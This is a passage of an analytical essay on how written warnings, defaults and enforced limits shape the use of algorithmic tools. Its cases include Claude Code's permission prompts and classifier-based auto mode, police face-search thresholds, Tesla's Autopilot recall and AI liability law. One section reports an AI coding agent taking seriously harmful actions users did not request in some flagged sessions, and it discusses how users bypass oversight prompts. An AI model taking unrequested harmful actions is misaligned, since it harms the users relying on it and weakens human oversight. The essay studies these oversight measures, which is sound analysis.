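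For most of the product's history, Claude Code asked for permission before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this "a safe default". Users could turn the checks off with an option that has a prominent warning, the word "dangerously", in its name.

Anthropic measured how people used these settings in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent proceed without asking in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By default, users still had to approve each action, so those who let the agent proceed had changed a setting to give it more autonomy. Anthropic attributes this partly to growing trust.

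Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among the most experienced. Anthropic's interpretation is that they stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. On that reading, they are not neglecting oversight, though they may appear to have dropped a precaution because nothing had gone wrong for a while.

The rise in interruptions is evidence for this reading, but it also has a more mundane explanation. People who approve every step can stop the agent by saying no, so they have little need to interrupt it. Without approval prompts, interrupting becomes the main way to object, so interruptions could rise even if people were paying less attention overall. The comparison is also between newcomers and people who stayed for hundreds of sessions, and those who stayed may have differed from the start.

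Users also have to be present to step in. Half of the agent's uninterrupted stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds, so most users were probably still at their desks when it finished. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A user who is at lunch, or who leaves an agent running overnight, will see a mistake only after the agent has made it.

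### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% from earlier in the year that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites. Anthropic concluded that many users were clicking through by reflex.

Users who approve most prompts may not be reading them, but the approval rate alone can't show this, just as a high dismissal rate for sepsis alerts doesn't show that nurses are careless. If three prompts in 100 ask to run a dangerous command, a user who reads them all and refuses those three has the same approval rate as one who reads none and refuses three harmless commands. Usage data are good for counting how often reviews took place, but they give little evidence of whether the reviews were useful.

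To support its conclusion, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of plans when the agent presented one for a whole task. People evidently do object when they get something worth reading. But they object to plans and commands for different reasons. Someone who rejects a plan may just want a different design, and Anthropic's documentation describes this choice as "keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. Users therefore didn't necessarily find the rejected plans unsafe.

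A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A user with such a rule is nominally in the mode that asks first, so counting sessions in that mode would overstate how much people supervise.

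Even bypassing the checks can be reasonable when the agent runs in a disposable virtual machine, where it can do little damage to anything else. Anthropic's documentation lists how much isolation each setting needs. The published figures don't separate these isolated sessions from ones on a laptop that stores company passwords.

### When the vendor changes the advice

Anthropic published the August figures to justify a new default. Since 14 August, new sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. By the autumn, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company was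 already using it.

Like ProctorU, Anthropic had a reason to show that customers weren't reviewing much. Anthropic also says in its announcement that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review, which is a selling point. The approval rate could still be accurate, but a vendor with years of logs can choose which figures to publish and when.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded them. Users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. The figures suggest that manual approval often failed to stop harm, but because they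 cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

The new default also changed what counted as following the vendor's instructions. A programmer who let the agent run unattended in July had turned off a precaution that Anthropic called safe, but one who did so in September, with the second model checking, was using the default settings. Gusto, which makes payroll software, was among the companies that adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

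Anthropic's documentation tells customers not to use auto mode "as a replacement for review on sensitive operations", and its announcement recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. The published figures don't measure whether customers follow this advice. An approval rate for all commands counts deleting a customer database the same as listing a folder, so a user could skip 99% of the prompts and still follow the advice fully. To measure compliance, Anthropic would have to identify the high-stakes changes and count how many a person checked before they went through.

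## Experiments and before-and-after comparisons: written advice, defaults and enforced limits

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it moved the routine check on dangerous commands from the user to the software. Safety engineers generally favour this kind of change. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks safe design first, protective measures second and information for users last. In the standard's order of preference, the manufacturer of a pump that feeds drugs into a patient's vein could limit how fast the motor turns, program the pump to require confirmation of a high dose or block it, or print the maximum dose in the manual.

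The ranking implies that, for algorithmic tools, moving an instruction from the manual into the settings or the code should change what people do more than rewording it would. The move might not make anyone safer, though, because a limit that nobody can break also stops people who have a good reason to break it.

The best test is random assignment. If a hospital randomly assigns half its doctors to get a warning and the other half a block, a large difference in what they prescribe almost certainly comes from the safeguard. Comparing one organisation before and after a change is weaker, since other things may have changed too. Comparing organisations that chose different safeguards is weaker still, because managers who buy stricter software may also train their staff better.

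### What a written warning has to get through

A written warning works only if the user sees it, reads it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and thinks following it is worth the trouble. If 80% of the users who reach each step complete it (an invented figure), only 33% (0.8⁵) will do what the warning asks. If the vendor prints the warning so large that everybody sees it, that rises to just 41%. A threshold that the software applies automatically doesn't depend on any of these steps.

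Officers don't have to remember Clearview's caution because it is printed for them, but readers can still decide that a well-placed warning isn't worth following. The judge in *Loomis* cited the risk scores despite the warning in the same report.

A written recommendation can also work at first and then wear off, as Kentucky's bail presumption largely did. A vendor that tested a new warning only in its first months could therefore badly overestimate its lasting effect.

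### Checking a machine's draft

An instruction to review drafts takes more effort to follow than most warnings, because the user has to follow it for every document. Hospitals have tried such instructions with language models that draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all of them needed editing before sending.

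This is moderately good news about human review, since a doctor who edits a draft has read at least some of it. But the researchers commonly measured editing by message length and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message the doctor sent. Edit distance can be large when a doctor cuts two friendly paragraphs but leaves in a wrong dose, and can be as small as one when the doctor corrects only the dose. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, so much of the editing may have been trimming.

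Many of the live pilots used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Doctors may read better drafts less closely, so a high editing rate in 2024 is weak evidence about how carefully they check drafts now.

Good writing can also mislead a reviewer, because a doctor who skims a draft and finds it kind and clear has learned little about whether it is correct. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, half written by an early GPT model and half by doctors. The model's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability, but not for accuracy or relevance. With so few replies, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

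A more direct test would plant known medical errors in some drafts and count how many the doctors miss, using simulated patients to avoid harming anyone. Researchers could also randomly assign doctors to see a warning, highlighting on doubtful passages, or neither, to measure how much each measure helps. The flying-squirrel sentence in Axon's police reports is a crude version of this test.

### Alerts that interrupt and alerts that refuse

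Prescribing software can interrupt the doctor with a warning but let them continue (a soft stop), or it can refuse the order (a hard stop). Infusion pumps likewise have soft dose limits that a nurse can override and hard limits that the nurse can't. Some systems fall in between by requiring a password to override an alert, which leaves the decision with the doctor but makes it harder to dismiss the alert by reflex. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines such a system at a Japanese hospital.

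Alerts that merely interrupt have a better record than their high override rates suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, mostly of alerts that interrupted the prescriber. Almost all of them reported an improvement in prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' outcomes reported a benefit there too. This is compatible with doctors overriding most alerts. If an alert appears on 1,000 dangerous orders and doctors override 90% of them, it has still stopped 100. (Journals may also be more willing to publish studies of alerts that worked.)

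The review found especially strong evidence of better outcomes in a study of dose-adjustment alerts for patients with weak kidneys. The reviewers suggest that clinicians already know these adjustments are important. If so, the alert worked well partly because it reminded clinicians of something they agreed with. The same software might achieve much less for an instruction that users think is pointless, such as one to apply a confidence threshold that hides useful leads.

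In a randomised trial in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It was meant to keep doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Some patients need both drugs and can take them with close monitoring. Four patients who needed immediate treatment had clinically important delays because of the alert, and the researchers ended the trial early. The alert left some way past the block, but this did not prevent the delays.

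A stricter safeguard can be worse even if it achieves perfect compliance, so a manufacturer can't choose between safeguards on compliance alone. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 orders for a risky pair of drugs are mistakes and 50 are justified. Each mistaken order that goes through has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a serious bleed. Doctors heed a soft alert for 20% of the mistakes and go ahead with the other 760, which cause about four bleeds. A hard stop prevents all of these but delays treatment for the 50 patients who need both drugs. If one delay in ten does serious harm, five patients are harmed and the soft alert is safer, but at one in 50 the hard stop is safer because it harms only one.

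The quality of the advice also matters. The same review mentions a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. The timing doesn't prove that the alert was responsible. If it was, the harm came from doctors following the alert, and an override log would have recorded them as compliant.

### A stricter threshold for British police

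Britain's police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office procured the algorithm and, together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents senior officers, provides the database. The Home Office is therefore in the position of a vendor, with the forces as its deployers, but the NPCC also has a say in the settings.

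In September 2024, police chiefs learned that National Physical Laboratory tests had found the facial recognition algorithm more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher confidence threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The order was reversed the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey reported this from NPCC documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025).

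The higher threshold almost certainly caused most of that fall, and it took effect without any officer having to read a manual, as the ranking of safeguards predicts. But the forces then persuaded the people who controlled the setting to change it back. A central threshold protects against a careless officer much better than it protects against deployers who agree that they don't want it.

The figures don't show how many good leads the police lost. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the best evidence on the effect of each threshold. The laboratory's researchers photographed 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. In the table, a false candidate means the software returned at least one face when the person was not in the database.

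| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False candidate, all searches | White people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would eliminate more than 90% of the searches that return a false candidate and lose fewer than two correct matches in 100. Black women would benefit most because they start with the highest error rate.

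Ratios between groups can be misleading here. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 greatly reduces the false candidate rate for both Black and white people, yet the rate for Black people goes from about four times the rate for white people to more than 100 times. The exact ratio at 0.80 means little, because the rate for white people is very small and its standard error is as large as the rate itself. A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more people in some groups than in others. At 0.90 it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

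If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, the fall in the share of searches returning a result, from 56% to 14%, would mean that most of the earlier results were wrong. If the new threshold was 0.90, the software would find 92% of the people who were in the database and return no false candidates. Fourteen results per 100 searches would then imply that about 15 of those searches were for someone in the database. At most 15 of the earlier 56 results could therefore have included the right person, and the other 41, nearly three-quarters, would have contained only wrong faces.

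Police pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's, which were in focus and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan and colleagues found that a threshold set on good mugshots rejects nearly all the correct matches once the pictures are poor enough, so a large share of the results lost to the threshold may have been right. The police database is also about 100 times the size of the laboratory's, which should mean more false candidates at any threshold. A 0.2% chance of a false candidate would become about 19% under the simple formula for repeated comparisons. The real figure would differ, partly because the laboratory's database had equal numbers from six demographic groups.

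The NPCC could have taken past cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect and counted how many of those matches scored above the higher threshold. That would have shown how many good leads the threshold would lose, separately from the bad ones it would remove.

### Does the check by eye make up for it?

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The Home Office responds that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every potential match, and that police always seek other evidence before they act.

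Which side is right depends on how good those checks are. At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means that about 10,500 fewer searches return results. Suppose that half of these would have shown the right person and half only wrong faces. The lower threshold then gives police 5,250 good leads a month that they would otherwise have missed, along with 5,250 lists of innocent people. If operators wrongly confirm a face from 2% of those lists, investigators look into about 105 innocent people a month. If they wrongly confirm one from 20%, the number is more than 1,000. The 2%, the 20% and the even split are all invented. The laboratory tested only the algorithm and explicitly did not examine whether operators correct its bias.

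Britain in effect gave up a safeguard in the software, but after the tests police reissued and promoted their training and guidance on these manual checks. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the system.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and CaraComp (2026), a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings on its website. In some cases officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and police did not always record their use of the system. Without a record, nobody can establish later why a person became a suspect. The findings contradict the claim that officers always look for other evidence, but "some cases" does not show how often they fail to.

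CaraComp also reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If that 74% is comparable with the NPCC's figure, searches now return candidates more often than before the threshold went up. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. However, the Home Office has said that at the police's setting the algorithm finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false candidates were much more common for Black people than for white people.

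Outsiders had little chance to object. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). As of that month, the NPCC's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, described the absence of known harm as "more by luck than design". The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because forces would have to recognise a wrongful arrest and trace it to a search they may not have logged.

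The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia. It originally expected the algorithm to be in use in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces will be able to adopt it from 2027. In 2025 the department said the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Someone will still have to choose one of those settings and keep it when forces complain. Cognitec's algorithm also had a setting at which it produced no false candidates for any group in the laboratory's test.

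The government also plans to create an oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The rollout would be a good opportunity for an experiment. If forces adopted the new algorithm in random order, with a fixed threshold and a log of every search, researchers could compare confirmed identifications and mistaken inquiries between forces that had switched and those still waiting.

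### Tesla's recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. A car owner who uses it is both deployer and end user. Instructions to pay attention fail if the driver stops following them after an uneventful half hour.

In December 2023, after an investigation by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla recalled every model it had made with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to a regulatory document reproduced by autoevolution, it is "foreseeable" that drivers will stop paying attention when controls are weak. This reasoning treats inattention as a design problem as well as the driver's fault.

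NHTSA (2024) describes the five parts of Tesla's remedy in a letter to the company. Tesla made the attention checks stricter near traffic controls off the highway and increased monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on. It enlarged the warnings and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It also added an enforced limit, under which drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week.

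The fifth part dealt with a confusing feature of the controls. Drivers ordinarily turned on Autopilot with two pulls. If they then nudged the steering wheel by accident, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept going at speed with nobody steering. Tesla added an option to start both with a single pull. With this option, a nudge switches off both, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

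Tesla left the single-pull option off in cars that received the recall update. Much like advice in a manual, it could help only owners who found it in a menu and turned it on. They could also turn it off again, even while driving. By May 2024, the regulator had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy. In five of them, an accidental nudge had cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The single-pull option would have switched off both, so it was presumably off in those five cars.

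Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone into showing that the fixes would improve safety. When the regulator's engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. That test doesn't show how well the new checks work when the camera can see the driver. After issuing the remedy, Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation. It is unclear from the letter whether this made the monitoring stricter or looser, but a vendor can do either with a software update.

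The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of the kinds it was meant to address. Judging whether it reduced them requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven and how often similar cars crashed before the remedy. The regulator asked Tesla for the missing data, including weekly mileage with and without the remedy, the number of attention warnings, and the number of cars with the single-pull option turned on.

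It also asked when Tesla had sent the update to each car and when the car had installed it. The sending date is probably the better basis for a comparison because owners don't control it. Owners who install updates promptly may be more careful drivers, so their cars might crash less often even if the update did nothing. If Tesla sent the update to similar cars on different days, researchers could compare their crash rates over the same weeks, though with so few crashes they might miss even a worthwhile effect.

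### Ways round a limit

The recall and the British reversal both involved safeguards that somebody could switch off. Users can also leave a limit in place and satisfy it in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a hospital's software may block the release of a drug until the nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband. The software can confirm that the barcode is the right one, but not that the patient was wearing it. If the scanner doesn't reach the bed, or the band is wet and won't scan, a nurse with six patients waiting may print a spare barcode and scan that instead. The log will then show full compliance, but the check will no longer catch a drug that goes to the wrong patient.

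The hospital in this example would do better to buy a longer cable than to discipline the nurse. Workarounds are often a sign that a limit is hard to live with, as the permission prompts in Claude Code were for the engineers at Gusto who bypassed them. Workarounds can be more dangerous than open overrides because managers believe the check is still working. An officer who edits a probe image until it scores above the threshold may leave no record, whereas overriding the threshold leaves one if the software asks for a reason.

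Prompts that require a response can also lose their effect when repeated, as Anthropic concluded about the prompts in Claude Code. Such a prompt would count as a protective measure in the ranking of safeguards, but it still depends on a person reading it.

A narrow limit is less likely to provoke these reactions. Software that rejects a probe image with five pixels between the eyes blocks only searches that were nearly worthless, so officers have little to gain from evading it. They have a strong motive to evade a threshold that hides three-quarters of results. Where justified exceptions are common, the vendor can provide a quick override that requires a reason and notifies a supervisor. The Department of Justice's archived guidance recommended something similar for face searches. The overrides also provide data on whether the limit is set correctly. If supervisors find that most of the recorded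 reasons are good, the vendor should loosen the limit before users find a way round it that leaves no record.

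## How much weight a written safeguard can bear: responsibility, law and risk estimates

An instruction can reduce accidents if customers follow it and shift blame away from the vendor if they don't. Even a warning that nobody reads may help the vendor in court, though it prevents no accidents. How much weight an instruction should carry therefore depends partly on who should be responsible when customers ignore it, and partly on how much risk remains when some of them do.

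### Who should answer for a departure

The case for blaming the deployer is partly that it knows things the vendor doesn't, such as how many nurses are on a hospital ward tonight or what else is in a police case file. A deployer that has read an instruction and departs from it has made a decision that the vendor usually can't see or veto. If vendors had to pay for such decisions, they would charge careful customers more or stop selling, and careless customers would have less reason to improve. The Pinellas sheriff's office took this position when it called Robert Dillon's arrest "a people problem".

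The argument fits Rite Aid well. Its vendor warned it about poor-quality photographs, and Rite Aid put the warning in its own rules but then trained staff to enrol as many people as possible. The argument is a poor fit for Washington County, where the sheriff's office used no confidence threshold, against Amazon's published advice. Amazon had worked with the office on the system, which ranks candidates however low their scores. A vendor that helps a customer depart from the documentation can't fairly say the customer alone made that decision.

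The opposite view is that a mistake people predictably make is a fault in the product. The US road safety regulator's case against Tesla's Autopilot rested on this idea, and Dillon's lawyer Nathan Wessler applied it to face search when he criticised the lack of technical safeguards. A vendor can fix the software once, whereas thousands of users have to remember an instruction every time. The vendor also hears from all its customers, so it can recognise a pattern in what looks to each of them like a single lapse. And if it can escape blame by adding a sentence to the manual, it has little reason to pay for a better design.

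In Dillon's case, software that measured the distance between the eyes might have rejected the photograph. But if the complaint is right, the investigator also withheld the licence plate results from the judge, which no face search product could have prevented. The argument therefore makes the vendor responsible for the search but not for the warrant.

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who later became a federal judge, offered a third approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a vendor could add a check on picture quality for $100,000, while 200 police agencies would each spend $5,000 a year training officers to judge pictures themselves. The vendor would be responsible for picture quality, because its check would cost a tenth of one year's training across all the agencies.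 The police would be responsible for checking where a suspect was on the day of the crime, because a detective can do that in an hour and the vendor can't do it at all. On this approach, responsibility depends on the particular instruction, and one arrest can involve failures by both parties.

OxRec, the Dutch reoffending score, is a harder case. Either the probation service or the developers could easily have guarded against the swapped formulas with a few worked examples. The service was probably better placed to do so, since it had the code, but a rule that makes one party fully liable lets the other be less careful. Each may also assume beforehand that the other should check.

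Calabresi's approach is the best guide to who should take which precaution, but it works poorly for assigning blame. An officer who hides evidence from a judge has done wrong even if a vendor could have prevented the search by spending a few dollars.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives duties to both vendors, which it calls "providers", and deployers. Its most detailed rules concern "high-risk" systems, which include police face searches, reoffending scores, exam monitoring and many medical devices.

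Article 9 requires providers to manage risk in roughly the design-first order that ISO 14971 sets for medical devices. A provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". A provider that could easily program a limit would therefore struggle to justify printing a warning instead. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it would not make a vendor responsible for a dishonest warrant application.

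The provider must also assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions and sales material, so a police force that skips a required review is probably misusing the system in this sense. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 65*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". After ProctorU's announcement, a provider of exam monitoring would find it hard to argue that unreviewed flags are unpredictable.

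*Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the instructions to explain the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. It also requires a design transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The vendor that described its product only as software for prioritising radiographs would have to supply much more information.

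Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. The article forbids police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face search of recorded footage.

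This legally requires deployers to follow the manual, but only to the extent that the manual contains more than disclaimers. The wording also allows for honest lapses, since a hospital that trained its staff and checked its logs may have taken appropriate measures even if one nurse ignored an instruction.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the wording of Articles 9, 13 or 26. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published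 only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

Even after those dates, a vendor can generally keep selling a model that was already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The same regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently well, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level.

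However, since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the ban without intending this use if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable technical measures to prevent them. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. For this kind of harm, legislators have largely accepted the argument that predictable misuse is a design problem, and a usage policy alone is unlikely to be enough for a provider to comply.

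### Does the Act cover OxRec?

The Dutch justice inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, because its developers derived its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners. It does not consider the three tools for sexual offences AI systems. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the argument about OxRec persuasive at first sight but see reasons for caution. In a Cox regression, the method OxRec uses, people choose the inputs and how they fit together, and the computer only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network can find combinations that nobody specified. But computer scientists also apply the term machine learning to some methods as simple as OxRec's, so the label partly depends on who is using it.

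If the inspectorate is right, this Act will require the employer of a probation officer with four tools to follow the instructions for only one of them. Article 26 would not cover the missing combined score for sexual offences, although the manuals are longer and the clients may be more dangerous.

It is also unclear who OxRec's provider would be. The Act's definition of a provider includes a public body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. The probation service programmed the formula into its own software, so it might be both provider and deployer. If so, it would have to meet the design duties itself and could not treat the Oxford researchers' papers as another provider's instructions.

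### An Autopilot crash in Florida

American law on defective products is mostly state law and varies by state. An influential summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unsafe. A warning generally does not excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed out the danger. Foreseeable misuse can therefore count against the manufacturer, though the user's own fault may reduce the damages it owes.

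*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these ideas to Tesla's instruction that drivers stay attentive, which a driver had ignored. In 2019 a man driving on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, looked down for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, so the limit existed only in writing. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

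In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury could find that the driver carelessly ignored a clear instruction and still hold the manufacturer liable for a design that relied on it. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and another jury might have divided the blame differently.

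The verdict may not help people harmed by the other tools discussed earlier. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it fits a missed stroke more easily than a wrongful arrest or a false accusation of cheating. American courts have also disagreed about when software counts as a product. Dillon is suing the police over how they investigated him, so his case is unlikely to settle what a face-search vendor owes the public.

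### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It does not list policing or criminal sentencing. It exempts medical devices overseen by the FDA and, for most purposes, healthcare providers subject to the federal health privacy law. Most of the police, court and hospital tools discussed so far therefore seem to fall outside its main rules.

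Colorado requires vendors of covered tools to describe intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, and to give instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and human review. Deployers must keep records, notify people that a covered tool is in use, and explain unfavorable decisions to them. Unlike the EU, Colorado imposes no general duty on deployers to follow the vendor's instructions.

The instructions matter more if somebody sues for discrimination. Courts must assign the vendor and the deployer each their share of the fault, and the vendor is not liable for a use that it did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or contract for. If a landlord chose tenants with a score that the vendor sold only for detecting forged documents, the vendor would not be liable under this provision for the resulting discrimination. If the vendor's sales page had promoted the score for choosing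 tenants, a contrary line in the manual would probably not protect it.

After an unfavourable decision, people can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the tool's output. This is a much better standard for review than a signature in a log, but it applies only after someone has received an unfavourable decision and asked for a review.

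Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 most offenders will get 60 days to correct a violation before facing action, if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the current fiscal year, only half of which falls after the start date. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asks for a grace period of at least 12 months.

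California's new rules also take effect on 1 January, and they give companies a reason to claim that people review the output. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company whose staff click through every result would fail this test, but an outsider would struggle to prove this without the kind of usage data that vendors rarely publish.

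### What departures do to the error rate

Someone deciding whether a tool is safe enough needs an estimate of how often it will cause harm in the hands of its actual users. Suppose that a tool leads to one serious error per 10,000 uses when people follow a certain instruction and 20 when they don't. All the numbers here are invented. If c is the share of uses in which people comply, the number of serious errors per 10,000 uses is

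1 × c + 20 × (1 − c) = 20 − 19c.

At 90% compliance, the rate is 2.9. A vendor that tested the tool only with people who followed the instruction would have reported a rate of 1, about a third of the true figure, and more than two-thirds of the errors would come from the 10% of uses it had not tested. ProctorU's customers reviewed 11% of flagged sessions. At that level of compliance, the rate would be about 17.9, not much better than with no instruction.

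A vendor can also use the formula to decide what to improve. At 90% compliance, better software that halved the error rate among people who comply would lower the total from 2.9 to 2.45. Getting half of the users who don't comply to follow the manual instead would raise compliance to 95% and lower the total to 1.95.

The 20 is harder to estimate than it looks. Deployers that follow instructions may also have more staff, better cameras or more experienced nurses, and so would make fewer errors anyway. If careless deployers would still make eight errors per 10,000 uses when following the instructions, persuading them to comply would prevent 12 errors rather than 19. A vendor that simply compared the two groups would overstate the value of its instruction.

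### When people skip the hardest cases

The calculation assumes that departures from the instructions are spread evenly, but they may not be. Officers are most tempted to use a bad photograph when they have no good one, and nurses are most likely to skip a check on a crowded night.

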